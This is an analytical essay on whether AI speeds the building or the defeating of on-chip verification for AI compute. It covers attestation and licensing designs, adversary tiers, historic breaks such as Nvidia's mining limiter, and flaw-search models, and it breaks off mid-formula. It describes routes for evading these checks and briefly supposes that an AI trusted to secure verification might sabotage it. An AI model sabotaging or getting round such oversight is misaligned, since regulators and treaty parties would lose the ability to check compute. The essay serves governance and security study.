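# Whether AI that speeds building chip verification equally speeds defeating it

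## What does chip verification do, and what would count as defeating it?

Chip verification means using technical features, in or around AI chips, to check where the chips are and what they compute. AI chips are specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Regulators are interested in them because they are physical. Anyone can copy code or data across a border in minutes, but a leading model may need more than 100,000 top-end chips, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), and only a few companies can make them. Governments that restrict chip exports, or agree to a treaty capping the size of training runs, need a way to check whether people comply. So far the rules mostly rely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European,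 American and British schemes all relied on figures that developers report about themselves.

Chip verification involves three parties. The builder designs, tests and maintains the verification mechanism. The verifier, such as a regulator or treaty body, relies on it. The circumventer tries to defeat or avoid it. The circumventer often owns the chips, which makes the problem harder than most computer security, where a machine's owner usually wants its protections to work. AI can now help the builder design and test the mechanism, and it can help the circumventer look for weaknesses in it. Which of them gains more depends on what the mechanism is and what it takes to break it.

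### From power-on to a signed report

The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip's silicon at the factory. Nvidia does this with the H100, a data-centre chip it announced in 2022. The key sits in the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secrets and that its other security checks depend on. The chip uses the secret key to digitally sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check a signature but not to produce one.

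When a chip powers on, it runs a short piece of code from read-only memory, which nobody can edit after manufacture. This code loads the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its functions, and runs it only if it carries a valid signature from an approved party, normally the manufacturer. This process is called secure boot. Many devices also have rollback protection, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes as a version number in secure memory. The chip rejects firmware older than that number allows, so the owner cannot go back to an earlier release with a known security hole. Because firmware constrains the chip for as long as it runs, a verifier who can trust the boot can also trust much of what the chip does afterward, for instance that it keeps a log of its work and that the owner cannot turn the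 log off.

The chip then does its work, perhaps under confidential computing, a hardware feature that runs a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how two parties who distrust each other could use it. Both inspect the program in advance, and each supplies encrypted data. The hardware runs exactly that program, and a signature confirms that the result came from it. A verifier could test a secret model this way without seeing the model or revealing the test questions to its developer. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

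The last step is the report. Meters on the chip record a quantity such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the readings with its secret key. The verifier checks the signature using the public key, which it received beforehand. A signed statement like this about a chip's identity, software or work is called an attestation. It proves only that the message was signed with the key. Whether the message is true depends on whether the firmware is sound, the meters are accurate and the key is still secret.

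The H100 has most of these parts, but Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where many customers share machines and want protection from one another and from the cloud company. Ansari quotes a report in which RAND, an American research institute, says these parts "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (a GPU is a graphics processor, the type of chip from which most AI chips descend).

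### What the checks are for

The simplest use of chip verification is to find out where a chip is, which is the aim of the US Chip Security Act. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers in time *t* can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and in practice nearer, because signals in cables travel more slowly and rarely in a straight line. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. However, the timing locates the key, so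 if someone copied the key out of the chip, another device could answer in its place.

Workload certificates are signed records of how a chip produced its results. They can show, for example, that a given model came from given code and data, or that a given text came from a given model. An owner could leave the record incomplete by discarding inconvenient certificates. Baker and colleagues would address this by making secure boot permanent, so that the chip always runs firmware that issues the certificates. The verifier would still have to recognise a model or dataset that the owner has deliberately obscured, and they list this as an open problem.

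Operating licences let a regulator enforce rules as well as check compliance. The chip needs a new signed permission periodically, and without one it slows down or stops. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues outline, a licence runs out after a set amount of computation. In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A third design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which can halt a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. If the regulator grants licences only in return for satisfactory workload certificates, a hidden data centre soon becomes useless. Licensing also creates a political problem, because whoever issues the licences can switch off other people's chips.

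The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, with a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. For strong guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor where data enters and leaves the AI chip, possibly inside a modified network card, so that nobody has to trust the AI chip's own workings. The rules can change later if enough of the parties named in advance approve. Checking past use only requires the enclosure to be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces. Promises about future use require it to be closer to tamper-proof and to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can reach the keys.

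Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding verification hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, with another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older, unprotected chips stop mattering for the most advanced AI. Firmware changes to existing chips would be much faster, but they would be only as secure as those chips already are.

### Four kinds of defeat

The rules in question concern thousands of chips running for months, so one chip compromised in a laboratory is usually only a warning. Verification is defeated when enough chips do forbidden work for long enough while the verifier believes they are not or, if the chips need a licence to run, when they run without permission. There are four main ways to do this.

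A firmware flaw is a mistake in the chip's low-level software that lets the owner run unapproved code or disable logging. Finding one may take months, but using it on the ten-thousandth chip takes little more effort than using it on the first. The builder can often fix the flaw with an update, unless it is in read-only memory.

A physical attack targets the silicon or the circuitry around it. The attacker needs physical access to the chip, special equipment and usually fresh effort for each chip. Updates can't reliably prevent this kind of attack.

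Forged or stolen keys make a chip's reports worthless even if the chip is intact. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations using only software. Another case is EntrySign, which Google researchers disclosed in March 2025. AMD had used one secret key across many processors to check updates to microcode, the innermost layer of a processor's instructions. As a result, according to Intel's yearly security report (2026), an attacker could make false updates that five generations of processors accepted as genuine. The manufacturer is also a risk. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design of attestation stops a chip maker and a spy agency from jointly producing valid signatures for a fake device. Each side would have reason to worry about that in an agreement between the United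 States and China.

The remaining way to defeat verification is to avoid the checked chips, by using older or smuggled ones, hiding a data centre, or spreading the work so thinly that no verifier sees all of it. The verifier then learns nothing useful, even though the mechanism works perfectly.

These categories overlap. EntrySign was a cryptographic mistake that allowed unapproved code onto the processor, and a physical attack on one chip could yield a key that is useful far beyond that chip. More importantly, the circumventer chooses the route. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational violator takes the route with the lowest chance of being caught, so a whole system's detection rate is roughly that of its weakest part. (They set aside differences in cost between routes, which would matter a lot in practice.) A builder who used AI to perfect the firmware would gain little if smuggling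 stayed easy.

### Who the circumventer is

How strong the features must be depends on who is attacking them. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts adversaries into three tiers.

The lowest tier is commercial actors, ordinary owners who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would realistically attack logic and seldom silicon, by changing firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising one type of work as another, or exploiting errors in the licence check. Such a company weighs costs against benefits, so the mechanism works if cheating costs more than complying. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle achieve this.

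The middle tier consists of well-funded groups outside government, working from countries that leave them alone. They can buy equipment for physical attacks and use it on selected chips, though not on an industrial scale. Cost is still the right standard, but the builder now has to use chip area to resist these attacks. Smartcards and payment terminals carry circuitry for this purpose, but Ansari doubts that a security block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for it.

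The most capable attackers are states with laboratories for taking chips apart. They can reverse-engineer a chip (work out how it functions from the finished product) and probe or alter individual circuits. Cost is a poor deterrent here, because a government may value the result more than any cost the builder can impose. But doing this work on thousands of chips is implausible even for a state, and an attack that leaves evidence can be discovered. Ansari therefore judges protection at this tier by whether attacks can be detected rather than by how much they cost. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of diversion rather than relying on unbreakable locks. The more serious threat from a state is an alteration to the design or at the factory, since that affects every chip in a production run.

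The tiers are one engineer's judgement, and their boundaries are not based on measurements. They are still useful for thinking about AI because they differ in both skill and equipment, and an AI model can supply a good deal of skill but no laboratory equipment. With a capable model, an ordinary company might attack firmware as well as a higher-tier attacker without getting any better at opening chips.

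### The record against human attackers

People broke such features fairly often before AI gave anyone much help. Baker and colleagues call the track record mixed at best. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to defeat Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component with a high security certification. They also cite failures of secure boot at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia, among others, and count 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust.

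That total comes from Intel, which publishes such counts partly to compare itself with AMD. In its later report, Intel says that between 2023 and 2025 AMD disclosed 77% more vulnerabilities in confidential-computing firmware and seven times as many in root-of-trust firmware. A count of disclosed flaws also rises when people search harder. Intel attributes 96% of the vulnerabilities it addressed in 2024 to its own security efforts, and a flaw that the builder finds and repairs first is a success for the builder. So 55 is not a count of defeats, but it does show that engineers at two of the most experienced chip companies were still shipping products with mistakes in the parts that verification would rely on.

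Phones are the main counterexample. Jailbreaking an iPhone, which means bypassing its secure boot to run software that Apple has not approved, was common in the early and middle 2010s. By 2024, according to a report that Baker and colleagues quote, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose operating system was several years out of date. Sustained effort by a builder can evidently make a device harder to break into. The comparison with AI chips is limited, though, because some methods are kept private and because a chip owner intent on cheating, unlike most phone owners, would delay updates for as long as the verifier allowed.

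Microsoft's Xbox One lasted longer still. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* dates the first compromise of its read-only start-up code to 2026, 12 years after the console's release, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that he had to build new tools to observe the hardware. The method requires modifying each console and does not work on the later One S and One X, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. AI may have contributed to such research by 2026, but in the years before that, the console withstood attacks by people working without it.

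Baker and colleagues lean towards grouping AI chips with the long list of failures rather than with the iPhone, at least for current chips and the next generation. Leading AI chips lack a separate region reserved for security functions, designers sacrifice security for speed, and in mid-2025 Nvidia offered outsiders no rewards for reporting flaws. Mistakes in silicon are also expensive to fix. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

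### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia once tried to restrict what buyers did with its chips. In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, running calculations to earn coins, were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 card (the software through which a computer operates the card) would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, a company spokesman said the same day that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

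The card went on sale on 25 February, and within three weeks Nvidia had released a test driver that lacked part of the code limiting mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the signature checks didn't help because the driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature, so the card accepted it. Nobody had to break any cryptography, because Nvidia had signed the wrong file. The driver had no expiry date, copies were already circulating, and miners had a good reason to keep it because they could earn about $5 a day from each card.

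In a second announcement, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling said Nvidia would extend the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which began shipping in late May 2021 under the label "Lite Hash Rate". One mining program recovered up to 70% of full speed, and another used the card's idle capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. NiceHash, a mining company, announced a full bypass on 7 May 2022, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported a day later. In a test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the bypass raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 77 million calculations a second to about 109 million.

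The full bypass came a little over 14 months after the first card launched, and Ansari would place most of the limiter's opponents in the lowest tier. The episode is only loosely comparable to verification. The limiter recognised a pattern in the work and reported nothing to anyone, while miners risked no penalty and could discuss their methods openly. The episode is therefore some evidence of how long a lock lasts, but almost none of whether cheating would have stayed hidden.

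Nvidia had also put a newer version of the limiter on two models, and it held when Tom's Hardware tried the NiceHash software on one of them, a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. Nobody learned how long it would have lasted, because Ethereum switched in September 2022 to a system that needs no mining, and Nvidia dropped the limiter the next month. A new driver removed it without any mention in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the removal on a card of its own. By then, mining was no longer close to profitable, even at full speed.

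## What is the symmetry argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

The people who got past Nvidia's mining limiter had little help from AI. Today both sides can use it, and a natural conclusion is that this changes nothing. If AI lets an engineer design a security feature in a tenth of the time, it presumably lets an attacker find the hole in a tenth of the time too, and a government waiting for AI to make chip verification reliable would be waiting in vain. This is the symmetry argument. In its strongest form it has four premises:

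1. Building a verification mechanism and defeating it take the same skills, such as reading chip designs, analysing firmware and searching for flaws, so AI that is good at one is good at the other.
2. Both sides have equally good AI at the same time.
3. The AI multiplies both sides' output by the same factor.
4. Multiplying both sides' output by the same factor leaves the outcome unchanged.

If all four premises are true, AI does not change the circumventer's chances of success. Rejecting that conclusion means rejecting at least one premise, but a false premise could favor either side. If the circumventer has better AI than the builder, for example, the argument fails and verification is easier to defeat than before.

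Premise 1 is largely true of the search for flaws. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, describes language models that find security flaws in the code defining a chip's circuits, work out their causes and suggest repairs. In a study it cites by Ahmad and colleagues, groups of language models proposed better repairs for a set of security bugs than earlier automated tools had. An observer could not tell which side was searching. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concedes that if an owner uses the chips its design monitors to look for vulnerabilities in a computer system, the hardware cannot detect whether the owner wants to repair or exploit them. The work differs once a flaw is found, because a builder has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get it onto every chip, while a circumventer has to turn the flaw into an attack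 that works and stays hidden.

Whether both sides have equally good AI, and whether it speeds up their work equally, are questions of fact. Premise 4 is a claim about how contests work, and it can be false even if the other three are true. Two evenly matched tug-of-war teams stay evenly matched if both double in strength. But suppose one person is clearing broken glass from a beach while another looks for a shard to cut a rope with. If both keep searching harder, the beach will eventually be clean, and the second person won't find a shard however hard they look.

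### Scher and Thiergart on highly capable AI

Scher and Thiergart (2024) devote an appendix of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to whether highly capable AI would make verification ineffective. Most of their report explains how verification could work, and they think many agreements are verifiable given enough political will. But they worry that governments may agree to restrain AI only once it is as good as human experts at many tasks. Governments would then be relying on mechanisms that engineers designed against today's attackers.

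Scher and Thiergart illustrate how much attackers might change by starting from Nevo and colleagues' description of today's strongest operations. Such an operation has roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and very few institutions can mount one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI at the level of human experts could make these operations far more common, and that a state's top-priority operation might look more like 100,000 AIs that match or exceed human experts.

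They then note that the builder can use AI too. Engineers can update some mechanisms over time, and AI can help strengthen them. For instance, automated researchers might improve the techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, which would make evaluations of rival countries' models more reliable. But they point out that on-chip mechanisms depend on hardware that is slow to replace, and that an AI the builder trusted to secure the system might sabotage it. New kinds of computer might break the cryptography. A superintelligent AI might find a new way to make advanced chips, so that monitoring today's supply chain no longer helped. They conclude that if such AI exists, verification will need new mechanisms, and that trying to design them now is probably futile.

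The appendix is often more like a rival to the symmetry argument than a version of it. A mechanism fixed in silicon doesn't improve after it is made, while its attackers keep getting better tools, so premise 3 fails in the circumventer's favour. The reply that mechanisms can be updated restores some of the balance, but Scher and Thiergart quantify only the attack. Whether 100,000 AIs are enough to defeat a mechanism depends on how many AIs are working for the builder and whether the builder used them before the chips left the factory.

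More optimistic writers have mostly not addressed the problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The paper makes four pessimistic assumptions to keep that conclusion robust: developers can train large models across many scattered data centres, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. These assumptions do not include AI-assisted attacks on the verification hardware.

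### The wider debate about attack and defence

Outside chip verification, people have argued for years about whether AI favours attackers or defenders in computer security. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that AI will help both but warns that it may help attackers more, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. *Deception and Detection*, in the journal *International Security*, concludes that AI helps defenders more, because cyberattacks depend on creative deception and defence has more to gain from automation. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term.

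These writers all expect a change but disagree about its direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, but it doesn't assume that the effects cancel either. It warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks, and that the balance may shift in ways that are hard to predict.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "balance". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including the incentive to attack, the amount each side has to spend, the damage done and the difficulty of the work. These can move in different directions. For example, AI might make attacks on chips cheaper but less likely to succeed. For chip verification, making flaws cheaper to find matters only to the extent that it lets more forbidden work go unnoticed.

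### Anderson's arithmetic

A familiar reason for pessimism is that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender must find them all. Anderson illustrated this with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a product as large as Microsoft's Windows 2000 with 1 million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who must stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

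With a million bugs in the product, one shows up every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson has Brian finding 100,000, which gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. After ten years Brian will have found it, but by then Paddy will have nine more. Brian still loses, despite having 10,000 times Paddy's resources, because he is unlikely to know about all of them. (Anderson's figure of 100,000 is a slip. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian finds 10,000 in a year, which makes his chance 1% and strengthens the point.)

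This describes where a contest starts, but the symmetry argument is about what happens when both sides then get help. With the corrected figures and no AI, Paddy ends the year with about one bug that Brian has missed. If AI multiplies both men's hours by 10, Paddy has about nine, and if it multiplies them by 100, he has about 37. At 1,000, Paddy can expect only 0.05, because Brian has found practically every bug. Giving both men the same help therefore leaves Brian worse off than he was without AI until the multiplier reaches about 650, and better off beyond that.

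Anderson considered what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs only 100 helpers, which is still far fewer than Brian needs. If half the bugs were the same kind of memory error, a better compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) could eliminate them together. The builder could also make the part that security depends on small enough to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract customers to the product.

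That commercial obstacle is weaker for chip verification, because a root of trust does not need to attract outside developers. The security blocks in Petrie's licensing design are also tiny, and a mechanism of that size might have dozens of flaws rather than a million. But the firmware around it is much larger, and a small core does not help if the circumventer can mislead it from outside.

The slogan that an attacker needs only one flaw is also too simple. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that it ignores much of what defenders do. Even without fixing any flaws, they can isolate parts of a system so that an attacker has to combine several flaws, make individual flaws harder to exploit, and detect intruders quickly enough to limit the damage. Detection matters even more against a cheater who has to stay hidden, because one slip is then enough to expose the cheater,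 as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe on scale

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) addresses premise 4 directly. It expresses the expected success of an attack as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. Premise 4 is then the claim that *F*(*sA*, *sD*) = *F*(*A*, *D*) for every multiplier *s*, so only the ratio between the investments matters. This is an unstated assumption in some well-known definitions of the balance. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the balance 3 to 1 if a state needs $3 million to defeat $1 million of defences, which implies that $6 million is just enough to defeat $2 million.

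Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason why that should be so. Their simplest counterexample is a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can go round it, so a country that doubles its spending and finishes the wall gets far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line left a gap along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of cost, and the German army exploited it in the Second World War. They think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

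They apply the same idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Suppose a system has ten flaws. If each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker finds one flaw and there is a 90% chance that the defender has missed it, so the expected number is 0.9. At five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of the ten, which gives 2.5. At ten units each, the defender has found every flaw, so the expected number is zero.

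Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early phase gap exploitation, because two sides who each look at a small part of the system will mostly look at different parts. In the later phase, defensive saturation, the defender has covered so much that few gaps remain. A better search tool has the same effect in their model as a larger investment, so equal help from AI should favour attackers at first and defenders later. They don't predict this for automated tools in practice, however. Tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect ambiguous.

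Not every contest follows this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the expected number of missiles that hit a warship defended by interceptors as *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *A* is the number of missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits. If both sides double their numbers, *D*/*A* stays the same but *A* doubles, so the expected number of hits doubles. The defender never reaches saturation, because interceptors can't fill the sky without getting in each other's way.

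Premise 4 is also roughly true in some contests. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intruder who has to get through a series of defences before the defender notices. The risk from each attempt depends on how quickly the defender detects intruders relative to how quickly the attacker gets past each defence. If AI doubles both speeds, that risk stays the same, although the total risk rises if AI also allows more attempts. The defender can partly control the ratio of the two speeds, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

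Chip verification includes both kinds of contest. Finding firmware flaws before the other side does is a search through a limited pool, so helping both sides equally changes the outcome. Detecting a tampered chip before it has done much forbidden work is a race, in which equal help may well cancel out.

### A pool of 100 flaws

Suppose a verification mechanism has 100 flaws. In a year the builder finds and fixes 30% of them. The circumventer, with fewer people and no access to the design files, independently finds 3%. A flaw is usable only if the builder has missed it, so the circumventer can expect 100 × 0.03 × 0.7 = 2.1 usable flaws.

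Now let AI multiply both efforts by *s*. Each additional year's worth of work finds the same share of whatever is left, so the chance that the builder misses a given flaw is 0.7^*s*, and the chance that the circumventer misses it is 0.97^*s*. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

100 × (1 − 0.97^*s*) × 0.7^*s*.

| AI multiplies both efforts by | Builder finds and fixes | Circumventer finds | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
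|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 30% | 3% | 2.1 | 88% |
| 2 | 51% | 6% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 3 | 66% | 9% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 5 | 83% | 14% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 0.7 | 53% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 46% | 0.04 | 4% |

Equal help favours the circumventer until the multiplier reaches about 2.7. The builder then starts to recover, and is better off than without AI once the multiplier passes about 5.7. Premise 4 fails almost everywhere in the table, first in the circumventer's favour and then in the builder's.

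A tenfold multiplier cuts the expected number of usable flaws by about two-thirds, but the last column shows that the circumventer still has a better than even chance of holding at least one, and one may be enough. Layers of defence help a good deal. If the circumventer needed a flaw in each of two separate mechanisms like this one, the chance of having both would fall from 77% without AI to 28% with the tenfold multiplier.

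The turning point depends mainly on what share of the flaws the builder has found. If the circumventer searches no harder than the builder, the turning point comes when the builder has found between 50% and 63% of them. Anderson's Brian reaches that point only at a multiplier of 100 because he starts with 1% of the bugs, while the builder in the table starts with 30%.

A real builder might start lower than 30%. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. If the builder, like the circumventer, found only 3% of the flaws in a year, tenfold help for both would raise the number of usable flaws from 2.9 to 19, and the help would have to exceed about 115-fold before the builder was better off than at the start. IFP's figure makes the builder's position look worse than it is, because the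 many engineers who secure ordinary chips also work on the parts that verification would use. But it still suggests that hiring more people now would be very valuable, since that raises the share of flaws the builder finds without helping the circumventer.

### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the pool of flaws is fixed, that repairs reach every device, that the two sides search independently, and that the builder searches at all.

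The pool of flaws may grow, because builders add features and release new chips, and AI makes it easy to write a lot of new code. If a tenfold multiplier came with ten times as much code and the same rate of flaws, there would be 1,000 flaws, and the circumventer could expect 7.4 usable ones instead of 0.7. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run therefore depends on defenders finding most of the vulnerabilities in their systems, and finding them faster than new ones appear. A builder can help meet that condition by keeping the mechanism small and rarely changing it.

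Repairs may also fail to reach the chips, because an owner delays the update or the flaw is in read-only memory. A few such flaws are enough to undermine the result. If 5 of the 100 could not be repaired, tenfold help would leave the circumventer with about 2.0 usable flaws, barely fewer than without AI, and twentyfold help would bring the number back up to 2.3.

Searches that overlap would help the builder. If both sides give the same AI the same firmware, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the builder's repairs will remove much of what the circumventer has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis confirms that such overlap favours defence. A careful circumventer would respond by using other tools or by searching where the builder's AI is known to be weak. Timing also matters. The model counts flaws at the end of the year, but a flaw that the circumventer finds in January and the builder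 repairs in June may already have allowed five months of forbidden work.

The argument also assumes that the builder will search for flaws, which may not happen. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to companies because attackers gain if they invest and defenders do not, whatever the defenders could have achieved. In the example above, a circumventer with tenfold help would have 26 usable flaws if the builder did not search.

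Anderson argued that people who could protect a system neglect its security when others suffer if it fails. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal was wrong, so they took care to protect their machines. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and the banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. The American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security. Chip verification has a similar problem, because the manufacturer makes the mechanism but the verifier bears most of the harm if it fails. Some of the manufacturer's customers would also prefer the mechanism to be weak.

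States also have a conflict of interest. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff discover a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. A government in a treaty on AI chips could face the same choice, because it would rely on the verification mechanism to check its rival but might one day want to defeat that mechanism at home. If it kept the flaws it found secret, its searches would add to the circumventer's search effort instead of the builder's.

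The shares of 30% and 3% are guesses, and a contest that IFP proposes could help replace them with measurements. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters of chips under mock agreements, with prizes for breaking an agreement undetected and for proving that another team had broken one.

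## Which steps of building and of breaking can AI shorten?

In the examples so far, AI speeds up everything each side does. In real projects, it can speed up only some of the work. AI can write code and analyse a chip design much faster than people can, but it can't make silicon etch faster or make a legislature act sooner. Building a verification mechanism and defeating one both involve thinking, physical work and institutional work, but in different proportions, so the same model can speed up the two sides by different amounts. If it does, premise 3 of the symmetry argument is false.

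| Builder's step | Kind of work | Circumventer's step | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the mechanism | Thinking, then negotiation | Obtain a chip | Buying or smuggling |
| Design the circuits | Thinking | Study it | Thinking, sometimes laboratory work |
| Write the firmware | Thinking | Find a weakness | Thinking, sometimes laboratory work |
| Test | Thinking, then physical trials | Develop an attack | Thinking, with trials on real chips |
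| Manufacture | Physical | Repeat it across the fleet | Copying a file, or labour on each chip |
| Certify | Institutional | | |
| Install | Physical | | |
| Update | Thinking, then waiting for owners | | |

### The builder's steps

A specification sets out what the mechanism must prove and which adversaries it must withstand. AI can draft one and look for gaps in it, but the verifier and the chip owners still have to accept it, which requires diplomacy if they are rival governments.

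Circuit design suits AI better because engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, and a simulator can show whether that code behaves as intended. An AI can therefore test and revise a design repeatedly without anyone making a chip. The survey of hardware security mentioned earlier found that language models already locate and repair security flaws in this kind of code. Writing firmware is ordinary programming and has the same advantage.

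An experiment in AI research, which is also done largely in code, suggests how large the gain on such work can be. IFP reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days managed 23%. But speeding up some tasks doesn't necessarily speed up the whole field. IFP also notes that, as of August 2026, tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities overall, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that capabilities were improving faster with its newest models. One possible explanation for Epoch's result is that the tasks AI had not sped up were limiting overall progress. A chip project has many more such tasks than a software project.

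Testing starts in simulation, where AI can help a great deal. It continues on the first real chips, where engineers measure signals, heat and cool the chips, and try to break in. A test of a tamper-proof enclosure may destroy the sample. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to set up shared hardware for such tests and to coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. AI could plan much of this work, but people would still have to buy the equipment, construct the building and connect the machines.

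Manufacturing takes months because a wafer of advanced chips goes through hundreds of physical processing steps in sequence. Certification then depends on how quickly outside laboratories and officials can examine the product. AI can help them read the documents, but in a treaty neither government would trust an assessment by an AI that its rival had chosen, so each would want its own examination.

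Installing new chips may be the slowest step. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it will take 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering. That time depends on how fast companies replace hardware, and better design tools have little effect on it. Firmware repairs are quicker, if the mechanism allows them, because they can reach every chip as soon as owners install them, and a verifier can set a deadline for installation.

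### The circumventer's steps

The circumventer has fewer steps to complete than the builder and less waiting between them. An owner who wants to cheat already has the chips, perhaps thousands of them, and needs nobody's approval. Studying the firmware means reading a large amount of low-level code, which AI does well. Finding a weakness and turning it into a working attack are also mostly thinking work, and the circumventer can check progress immediately, because the chip either runs the forbidden code or doesn't.

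A circumventer gets no such feedback on concealment, because they can't ask the verifier whether a forged report looks convincing. A failed trial could also reveal the whole plan. AI can help predict what the verifier will notice, but the prediction goes untested until the attack is in use.

Repeating the attack across the fleet is quick if the attack uses a firmware flaw. If the attack is physical, this last step may take longer than all the others combined.

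### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes time *T*, and AI can speed up a share *f* of it by a factor *s*. That share used to take *fT* and now takes *fT*/*s*. The rest, (1 − *f*)*T*, takes as long as before. So

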